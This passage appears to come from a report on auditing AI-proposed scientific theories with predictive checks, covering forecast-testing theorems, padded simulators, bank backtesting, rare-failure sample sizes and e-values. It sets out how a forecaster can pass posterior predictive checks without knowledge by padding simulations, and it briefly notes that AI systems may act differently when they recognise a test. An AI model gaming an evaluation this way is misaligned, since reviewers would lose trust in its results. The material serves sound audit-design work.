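This information makes a difference when data are unlimited. *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction* (Dekel and Feinberg, 2005) assigns each theory a set of infinite sequences that has probability one under the theory but is otherwise "small" in a technical sense. For a coin that comes up heads 35% of the time, the set could contain the sequences whose long-run share of heads is exactly 35%. The theory fails if the observed sequence is outside its set. Dekel and Feinberg proved that, for some test of this kind, no forecaster can be sure of passing by randomising,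 because every randomising forecaster is certain to fail on uncountably many sequences. Their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed such a test explicitly and without that assumption. But they do not claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail it, or confidently recommend using it. The sequences on which the forecaster fails form a large set in a topological sense, but they may be very improbable. The test can be modified to reject theories after finitely many observations, with a small risk of rejecting a correct one, but nobody can say in advance how many observations it will need.

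A sealed dataset has a fixed size, so a reviewer can be fooled even after receiving the forecaster's full distribution in advance. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) proved in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* that, for any fixed number of observations, an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can pass it with almost the same probability as an informed one, whatever the data turn out to be. This holds even if the tester examines the whole theory, provided only that the test rarely rejects a correct theory and the forecaster may propose any theory.

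Sometimes the forecaster does not need to randomise. Suppose a reviewer announces two checks on a sealed sequence of twenty ones and zeros, the number of ones and the number of switches. A theory fails if either value falls in the top or bottom 2.5% of its simulations. The forecaster knows nothing about the sequence and submits a fair-coin model. This model fails on the sequence from the first section, which has three switches, because only 0.2% of fair-coin sequences have three or fewer.

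Now suppose that the forecaster pads the simulator with extreme datasets:

| Simulated dataset | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Twenty zeros | 3% |
| Twenty ones | 3% |
| Ones and zeros alternating | 3% |
| Tosses of a fair coin | 91% |

This theory passes both checks on every possible dataset. However many ones or switches the real data contain, at least 3% of the simulations have as many or more, and at least 3% have as many or fewer. On the real sequence, the share of simulations with three or fewer switches rises from 0.2% to 6.2%.

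Adding more checks does not make it much harder to pass without knowledge. If the reviewer runs 24 checks and lowers the thresholds to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, the forecaster needs only a little over 5% padding in total, provided that each discrepancy has a largest and a smallest possible value. A plot of the simulated switches would expose this crude padding, because it would show odd spikes at 0 and 19. The forecaster could instead use a smoother distribution by simulating from the coin model's uniform prior. Each of the 21 possible counts of ones then has a probability of 4.8%, so the check on the number of ones can never fail, and the theory looks like an honest expression of uncertainty.

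### Comparing the theory with a rival

The padded simulator does badly when compared with a better theory. Suppose that under a rival theory each value has a 75% chance of repeating the one before. About 15% of the rival theory's simulations have exactly three switches, compared with 0.17% of the padded ones, so the real result is about 90 times as probable under the rival theory. Padding keeps the real result from looking extreme without making it more probable.

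More generally, if one of two forecasters knows the true distribution, the betting test's limit means that the other's theory has at most a one in 20 chance of making the data at least 20 times as probable as the true distribution does. This holds for any theory chosen without seeing the data. The reviewer can compare the forecasters without knowing the true distribution. If neither forecaster knows it, the winner's theory may still be wrong, only less so than the other's.

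Comparisons of this kind received little attention for a long time. *On comparison of expert* (2017) found only two earlier exceptions in the literature on testing experts, one by Al-Najjar and Weinstein and the other by Feinberg and Stewart.

If there is no rival, a reviewer can use a baseline such as a fair coin. Olszewski and Sandroni describe a test that excludes theories whose forecasts are too often close to 50%. Any other theory passes only if it makes the data at least K times as probable as a fair coin does. If the data come from a fair coin, every theory has at most a 1/K chance of passing. So however the forecaster randomises, there is at least one dataset on which they will probably fail.

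A correct theory can now fail, because the process might really be a fair coin. This seems acceptable for many audits, because a theory that predicts no better than a coin gives the reviewer little reason to credit the AI system with a discovery, even if it is true.

Other restrictions on theories help less. In an *exchangeable* theory, the order of the observations does not matter. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) constructs a test that an ignorant forecaster limited to such theories cannot pass by randomising, even though the tester sees only the forecasts actually made. But the test needs unlimited data, and with a fixed number of observations such a forecaster can still pass.

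### Limits on computing power

The theorems about ignorant forecasters do not cover how much computation the strategy takes. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) designed tests that are quick to run but computationally extremely hard to pass without knowledge.

One of the tests treats the sequence of ones and zeros as a code for a large number followed by some possible prime factors. The tester checks the factors by multiplying them. The forecaster fails if the factors are correct but the forecasts made once the number was known gave them a probability below some small limit.

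An informed forecaster rarely fails, because events with a tiny probability under the true distribution rarely happen. An ignorant forecaster has to be ready for any number, so it must always give the number's correct factors a reasonable probability. Anyone who could do that could use the forecasts to find the factors. Fortnow and Vohra think a fast method for finding them is unlikely to exist, and many encryption systems depend on there being none. A second test would require the ignorant forecaster to solve even harder problems.

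These tests do not require the whole theory, but they detect an ignorant forecaster only if Nature produces sequences that contain the answers to hard problems. Records of rainfall or hospital admissions do not normally contain prime factors. The padded simulator also shows that passing ordinary checks can take very little computation. Limits on computing power therefore do little to protect a typical posterior predictive check, especially when the forecaster has far more computing power than the reviewer.

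### Predictions that a class of tests cannot tell from reality

Another response is to decide which tests matter and require the predictions to pass all of them. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea for systems that predict outcomes for individuals, such as whether a patient will fall ill.

*Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) sets out the simplest version. Someone draws a person at random and shows a test that person's details and an outcome. The outcome is either real or simulated from the predictor's probability for that person. The test then accepts or rejects the pair. The predictor is *outcome indistinguishable* for a class of tests D if, for every test d in D,

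|Pr(d accepts a real outcome) − Pr(d accepts a simulated outcome)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. This is close to a predictive check, with d in the role of the discrepancy.

A wider class of tests makes the requirement harder to meet. Suppose half the people in a town have an 80% chance of an illness and the other half a 20% chance, but the predictor gives everyone 50%. A test that uses only whether someone is ill cannot distinguish the simulations from reality, because half the people are ill in both. A test that also uses the person's risk group can distinguish them, because people who are both high-risk and ill make up 40% of the town in reality but only 25% in the simulations.

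Giving the tests more access to the predictor also makes the requirement harder to meet. Suppose that everyone's true chance of illness is 50%, but the predictor gives 90% to people with even patient numbers and 10% to the rest. Few reviewers would think to group patients by number, but a test with access to the predictions can detect the error without doing so, because ill people with a prediction of 90% make up 25% of people in the real data and 45% in the simulated data. With still more access, the tests can use predictions for other people or the predictor's code. Dwork and colleagues show how to build predictors that meet the requirement at every level of access, but prove that the stricter levels can require much more complex predictors.

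This approach makes use of what Foster and Vohra discovered. If users only need the predictions to be right in certain respects, it does not matter whether the predictor achieved this by understanding or by strategy. That may be enough for a hospital planning its number of beds, but a reviewer who wants to know whether a theory is true needs more, because a theory that passes every test in the class may still fail one outside it.

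### Training a model to pass

An AI developer could unintentionally produce a model like the padded simulator. Training a model on a published list of discrepancies, or keeping whichever of many versions passes, favours anything that helps it pass. The model may become more accurate in those respects, or its predictions may just become vaguer. AI systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

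Even when the improvement is real, a reviewer learns less from a pass once the model has been trained on the number of switches. This training has much the same effect as fitting the coin model to the number of ones. A pass on sealed data still shows that the model predicts switches well, but it gives little evidence about whether the rest of the theory is correct.

### Keeping the discrepancies secret

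A natural precaution is to choose the discrepancies after the developer has frozen the simulator. Suppose that the reviewer of the padded simulator now adds a third check, the covariance between neighbouring values:

C = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ₊₁ − x̄)

Here x̄ is the average of the sequence. C is large and positive when the values come in clumps. It is zero for twenty identical values and negative for an alternating sequence, so none of the padding helps the theory pass. The real sequence has a C of about 2.8, and the theory fails because only about 0.1% of the padded simulator's datasets have a value that high.

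But the forecaster could easily have got the theory through the check by making 3% of the simulated sequences ten ones followed by ten zeros, because no sequence has a higher C. The check worked because the forecaster did not expect it, rather than because the reviewer chose it late.

The theorems support this distinction. Their definition of a test already allows the tester to tailor the check to the theory. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that the forecaster doesn't need to see the test first, only to anticipate it correctly. If a reviewer always picks discrepancies by the same predictable method, waiting until the theory is fixed gives no protection.

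Choosing the discrepancy at random is not enough either. If the forecaster knows the probability of each choice, there is still a strategy that is likely to pass on every dataset, averaged over both sides' random choices. Drawing from a large pool does increase the padding needed. If the reviewer picks one of 24 checks and uses the full 5% threshold, a forecaster could need up to 120% padding to be safe from all of them, which is impossible. The forecaster would have to use extremes that overlap between checks, randomise or accept some risk.

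Keeping the test truly secret is more effective, because no forecaster can be ready for every test at once. Olszewski and Sandroni illustrate this with two yes-or-no observations, which have four possible results. They define one test for each result, which a theory fails if that result occurs and the theory gave it a probability below 5/8.

A forecaster who knows which result will be tested can always pass by giving that result a probability of 5/8. But a theory can give only one result such a high probability. However the forecaster randomises, at least one of the four results will get that probability at most a quarter of the time. A tester who anticipates which result that is can choose the test for it, and if that result occurs, the forecaster will fail at least three quarters of the time. These tests are only an illustration, since each could reject a correct theory more than 60% of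 the time.

Reviewers tend to choose obvious discrepancies, such as averages, extremes and correlations between neighbours, and a capable AI system could guess many of them. A critic built on the same language model as the system under review might be especially predictable. Reviewers could get ideas from several unrelated sources, including subject experts who know what a wrong theory would probably miss. They also need new discrepancies for each audit, because developers can train on any that become public.

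Keeping the discrepancy measures secret makes it harder for a developer to prepare for particular checks, but a sufficiently vague theory may pass them anyway. Comparing the theory with a rival or a baseline penalises vagueness even if the developer knows about the comparison in advance. If a reasonable rival exists, the comparison is probably the better choice for a reviewer who can use only one method.

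Researchers could find out how serious the problem is by training simulators to pass the checks. They would give some simulators useful data and others only a published list of discrepancies, and reward both for passing the checks on the list. They would then test all the simulators on new data, using the published discrepancies, discrepancies drawn at random from a known pool, and secret discrepancies from independent reviewers. They would also compare each simulator with a simple baseline.

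If the simulators without useful data passed the published checks but failed the secret ones, that would show the value of choosing checks late. If they passed both but lost to the baseline, reviewers should rely on comparison with the baseline instead. The experiment should also include reviewers whose methods the developers have had time to study, because secret discrepancies might work well in the first few audits and then become predictable.

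## How much data a predictive audit needs

Even when the tests are secret, the reviewer needs enough observations to tell a good model from a bad one. How many depends on how large the fault is and how often it shows up. Banking has the longest record of this problem, because supervisors have been checking banks' private risk models against daily results since the 1990s.

### Backtesting banks' loss forecasts

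A bank that trades in shares, bonds or currencies must hold capital, which is its owners' money, against possible losses. With supervisors' approval, it can use its own model to help set the amount. Each day the model produces a loss limit that the bank's losses should exceed on only 1% of days. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standard for bank regulation, uses a predictive audit called backtesting, which compares these limits with the actual results over 250 trading days, or about a year.

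The supervisor counts the breaches, meaning the days when the loss exceeded the limit:

- **Green, 0 to 4 breaches:** the bank multiplies its modelled capital requirement by 1.5, the normal factor.
- **Amber, 5 to 9 breaches:** the factor rises to between 1.70 and 1.92.
- **Red, 10 or more breaches:** the factor rises to 2, or the supervisor forbids the bank to use the model.

If the model is correct and the days are independent, the number of breaches follows a binomial distribution:

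Pr(k breaches) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. A correct model averages 2.5 breaches. The probabilities of zero to four breaches add up to 89.2%, so a correct model leaves the green zone 10.8% of the time. If the limit actually covers only 98% of days, 0.02 replaces 0.01 in the formula, and the model stays in the green zone 43.9% of the time.

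The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives these probabilities for several faulty models. The second column below adds how much too low each limit would be if daily results followed a normal distribution.

| Days the limit really covers | Error in the limit | Stays green | Reaches red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | none | 89.2% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 12% too low | 43.9% | 3.0% |
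| 97% | 19% too low | 12.8% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 29% too low | 0.5% | 80.5% |

A year of data is enough to reveal a large error but often not a moderate one. The Basel Committee concludes that no single cut-off makes it rare both to reject an accurate model and to accept an inaccurate one, so it created an amber zone for inconclusive results. When a model falls in this zone, the supervisor should encourage the bank to provide more information about the model itself.

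More data would help. If 16 or more breaches in 1,000 days counted as a failure, a correct model would fail just under 5% of the time, and the model that covers 98% of days would fail about 85% of the time. But collecting that much data takes four years, and by then the markets and the bank's portfolio will have changed.

The count also leaves out the size and timing of the breaches. A loss just above the limit counts the same as one ten times larger, and five breaches in one week count the same as five spread over a year. Breaches tend to cluster in a crisis, but the binomial formula assumes they are independent.

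### What supervisors require besides backtesting

After decades of backtesting, supervisors still do not rely on it alone. The general provisions of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* also require a bank's models to be conceptually sound. A unit separate from the developers must validate every model at least once a year and test its assumptions, such as the use of a normal distribution. Supervisors and external auditors can ask to see a model's specifications and parameters.

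Countries are adopting the current Basel rules on different schedules. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), Canada and Japan already apply them, the EU will from January 2027, and the UK will apply the part on internal models from 2028. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve was still preparing its final version on December 1. The rules that these replace use the same 250-day count.

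The new rules add a second predictive test, which checks whether the risk model tracks the daily profits and losses of each trading desk. The European Commission found that desks were having difficulty passing it, though not necessarily because their models were deficient. Its June 2026 act, which could still be vetoed when adopted, would therefore use the test only for monitoring, not as a condition for approval, until the end of 2029.

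American guidance also combines the two approaches. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists both conceptual soundness and comparison with real outcomes as components of validation. It says that for some models, interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind them. But the guidance is not enforceable, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are too new and fast-changing. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another US bank regulator, says that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of such systems.

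### Failures too rare to observe

A bank's model should produce two or three breaches a year, so auditors have some to count. Many of the AI failures that people worry about are much rarer, and an audit may not find any.

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence:

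p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It gave the limit of 2.5% for Worden's program that passed 120 multiplication tests.

A harm that occurs once in 100,000 queries would happen about ten times a day in a system that answers a million queries a day, but an audit of 3,000 queries has only a 3% chance of detecting it. If the audit finds no failures, the reviewer can rule out only rates above one in 1,000, which is 100 times the actual rate. Showing that the rate is at most one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 queries without a failure, or about 474,000 if one failure occurs.

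Someone also has to judge the answers. At five minutes each, 300,000 answers would take one person 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. Software could judge them much faster, but its error rate would have to be well below one in 100,000, or its mistakes would outnumber the real failures.

A reviewer who knows where the harm can arise needs fewer queries. If the harm occurs in one in 100,000 queries overall, but only within a recognisable 1% of them, such as those about drug doses, the rate within that group is one in 1,000. About 3,000 queries from the group would then be enough. This works only if the reviewer is right about where the harm can arise, and the audit provides no evidence about the other 99% of queries.

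### A check on six measurements

Scientific data can be even scarcer. *Amortized Transport-Map Likelihoods for Hierarchical Inverse Problems with Application to Wetting* (Bonart, 2026) uses photographs of a hole in a liquid film to infer how the film wets a surface. The real data are six hole sizes, from which the model has to estimate fifteen parameters.

For each hole, Bonart compared the measured radius with the posterior predictive distribution. All six radii fell inside the central 50% interval. Bonart writes that this check "has little power", because there are only six measurements and the model had already used them.

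All six measurements fell inside their 50% intervals, which illustrates the second problem. If the measurements had been new and independent and the intervals correct, about three should have fallen inside, and the chance of all six doing so would have been one in 64. Fresh data would not have solved the first problem, because six out of six inside the 90% intervals would still be compatible with intervals that miss 39% of the time.

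The inference is easier to test than the theory, because the analyst can simulate as many datasets as time allows. Bonart ran two studies of 200 simulated datasets each, laid out like the real photographs. The studies showed signs of miscalibration in parameters that describe the apparatus, which the check on six radii had not revealed. But simulated data come from the theory, so they cannot show whether the theory describes real liquid films.

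### Flexible theories are harder to test

Extra data help less when a model can fit almost anything. Cademartori (2023), in *Identifiability and Falsifiability*, shows that adding parameters to a model tends to make it harder to determine the parameters precisely from the data, to detect a poor fit, or both.

A model of two observations shows why. Each observation has a standard deviation of 1, and a single unknown coefficient raises or lowers the second observation. The model predicts that the first will be close to zero, so a first observation of 5 would count strongly against it. Suppose that an analyst adds a second coefficient with a vague prior:

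- **It affects the same observation.** The data determine only the sum of the two coefficients, not either one. But the model still predicts a first observation close to zero, so it can still fail.
- **It affects the other observation.** The data now determine both coefficients, but the model can match any pair of observations. A check on either observation gives a p-value of about one half whatever the data are.

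If the new coefficient affects both observations, the model loses some of each property.

Cademartori measures the two properties using *mutual information*, the amount that one quantity reveals about another:

- I(θ; y) is how much the data reveal about the parameters. A low value means that the parameters are poorly determined.
- I(θ; yʳᵉᵖ | y) is how much a replicated dataset would add to that. A high value means that plausible parameter values still disagree about what new data should look like, and averaging over them can hide a misfit.

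The theorem gives an upper bound on the first quantity and a lower bound on the second. Adding parameters tends to worsen these bounds, and an expansion that does not worsen one is more likely to worsen the other. The theorem does not prove that every large model must make this trade-off. It requires several technical conditions, and Cademartori warns that the bounds may be loose and may not describe an individual model. A prior that links the parameters strongly enough can also avoid the problem.

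In another of Cademartori's examples, averaging hides a misfit. The observations are −10 and 10, but the model assumes that both come from a distribution with the same centre θ and a spread of about 1. The plausible values of θ lie near −10 or near 10, and each makes one of the observations almost impossible. Yet the posterior predictive p-value for each observation is about 0.165, because the check averages over both groups of values.

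Cademartori proposes computing a separate p-value for each posterior draw of θ, but an unlabelled file of simulations isn't enough for this. In this case, a better discrepancy, such as the distance between the two observations, would also work. They are 20 apart, while pairs simulated from the model usually differ by only one or two.

An AI system could propose a theory with thousands of adjustable parameters. Holding out data prevents anyone from tuning these parameters to the test observations, but uncertainty about their values still makes the theory's predictions vague. The reviewer could ask the developer to fix some parameters, or link them to each other, before the audit. This makes the theory easier to reject if it is wrong, so passing the audit is stronger evidence for it.

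### The price of many discrepancies

Testing more discrepancies increases the chance of finding a fault but also the chance of a false alarm. If a reviewer runs 24 independent checks at the 5% level, a correct theory will fail at least one of them 71% of the time.

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the permitted error rate by the number of checks. For 24 discrepancies, this gives the threshold of about 0.002 mentioned earlier. At that threshold, a check that would have detected a fault 80% of the time at the 5% level detects it only 39% of the time. Doubling the data restores the power to about 80%. With 1,000 discrepancies, the reviewer needs about three times the original data, so the amount of data needed grows slowly once the list is long.

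Bonferroni's correction is too strict when the discrepancies overlap, as the variance and the largest value often do. The reviewer can use the simulated datasets to allow for this:

1. Compute a p-value for every discrepancy in the real data, and note the smallest.
2. Treat each simulated dataset as if it were the real one, and note its smallest p-value in the same way.
3. Find the share of simulated datasets whose smallest p-value is at least as low as the real one. This share is a single p-value for the whole set of checks.

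The correction has to cover every discrepancy the reviewer tried, not just those in the final report. In one of Bonart's calibration studies of 13 parameters, the smallest p-value was 0.0087. A correct model would produce at least one value that low in 13 independent tests about 11% of the time, although the same value from a single test would look like a clear sign of a fault.

### Tests that allow continual looking

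A reviewer may also test the same model repeatedly as outcomes arrive. A bank's correct model that is tested separately each year has a 43% chance of leaving the green zone at least once in five years. Daily checks raise that chance further. A reviewer who keeps repeating an ordinary test at a fixed significance level can eventually reject almost any correct model.

Dawid and Vovk's betting test avoids this. Suppose the gambler uses the initial £1 to bet that a bank's loss limit covers 98% of days instead of 99%. Each breach doubles the gambler's money, because a breach is twice as likely at a rate of 2% as at 1%. Each day without a breach multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1%. If the bank's model is right, the bet is fair:

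0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1

The gambler's expected capital therefore stays at £1. The chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20, since otherwise a gambler who stopped at £20 would make a profit on average. So the reviewer can check every day, stop at any time and still keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%.

After 250 days with five breaches, the gambler has £2.66, which is weak evidence even though the model has entered the amber zone. Eight breaches give about £22 and ten give about £90. If the limit really covers 98% of days, reaching £20 takes a little over three years on average. If it covers only 95%, the same bet takes about half a year, so a large fault can end the audit early. The flexibility to stop early reduces power somewhat, and a reviewer who committed to a single test after 1,000 days would detect the 98% model more often by that date than the gambler would.

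Glenn Shafer (2021), in *Testing by Betting*, argues that the gambler's winnings are easier to understand than p-values as a measure of evidence. Shafer also suggests a formula for converting a p-value into winnings:

winnings = 1/√p − 1

A p-value of 0.05 is worth only about £3.50, and a p-value of 0.01 is worth £9. Converting p-values this way lets a reviewer use the method with an ordinary holdout check, as long as the check does not reject correct models too often.

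Later work calls such a score an *e-value*, meaning any non-negative score whose expected value is at most 1 when the theory is correct. Reviewers can multiply e-values from successive audits, even if they ran the second audit only because the first looked suspicious. If one audit turns £1 into £4 and the next, on new data, multiplies that by five, the combined e-value is 20.

When the reviewer tests several discrepancies on the same data, they average the e-values instead, which amounts to splitting the original £1 equally among the bets. With 24 discrepancies, a single successful bet has to multiply its stake by 480 to bring the total to £20, so testing more discrepancies still raises the return that a single success needs.

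### Which claims are within reach

The table gives the approximate number of independent observations needed for each claim. The first three rows assume a false alarm rate of 5% and at least 80% power. The other rows assume that the reviewer sees no failures and wants 95% confidence.

| What the reviewer wants to find out | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| Whether events forecast at 50% really happen 60% of the time | 200 |
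| Whether a 99% loss limit really covers only 98% of days | 1,000 |
| Whether events forecast at 50% really happen 51% of the time | 20,000 |
| Whether failures are rarer than one in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Whether failures are rarer than one in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Whether failures are rarer than one in a billion | 3 billion |

An audit with a few thousand known outcomes could detect badly calibrated forecasts and many common errors. It could also support the claim that failures are rarer than one in 1,000. Showing that they are rarer than one in 100,000 may be feasible if software can judge the answers reliably, or if the reviewer knows which queries are dangerous. No realistic audit could establish a rate of one in a billion just by waiting for failures, and nobody can measure the frequency of a catastrophe that would happen only once.

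The observations also have to be independent. A developer might produce 300,000 test queries by rewording 1,000 questions 300 times each, but a single misunderstanding could affect every version of a question. If the results for two versions of the same question have a correlation of 0.1, the set carries about as much information as 9,700 independent queries.

For some theories, the outcomes arrive too slowly. A theory that forecasts the winner of American presidential elections gets one new result every four years, so 200 results would take 800 years. The reviewer could test its forecasts for individual states instead, but a national swing moves many states together, so 50 state results from one election provide much less information than 50 independent results.
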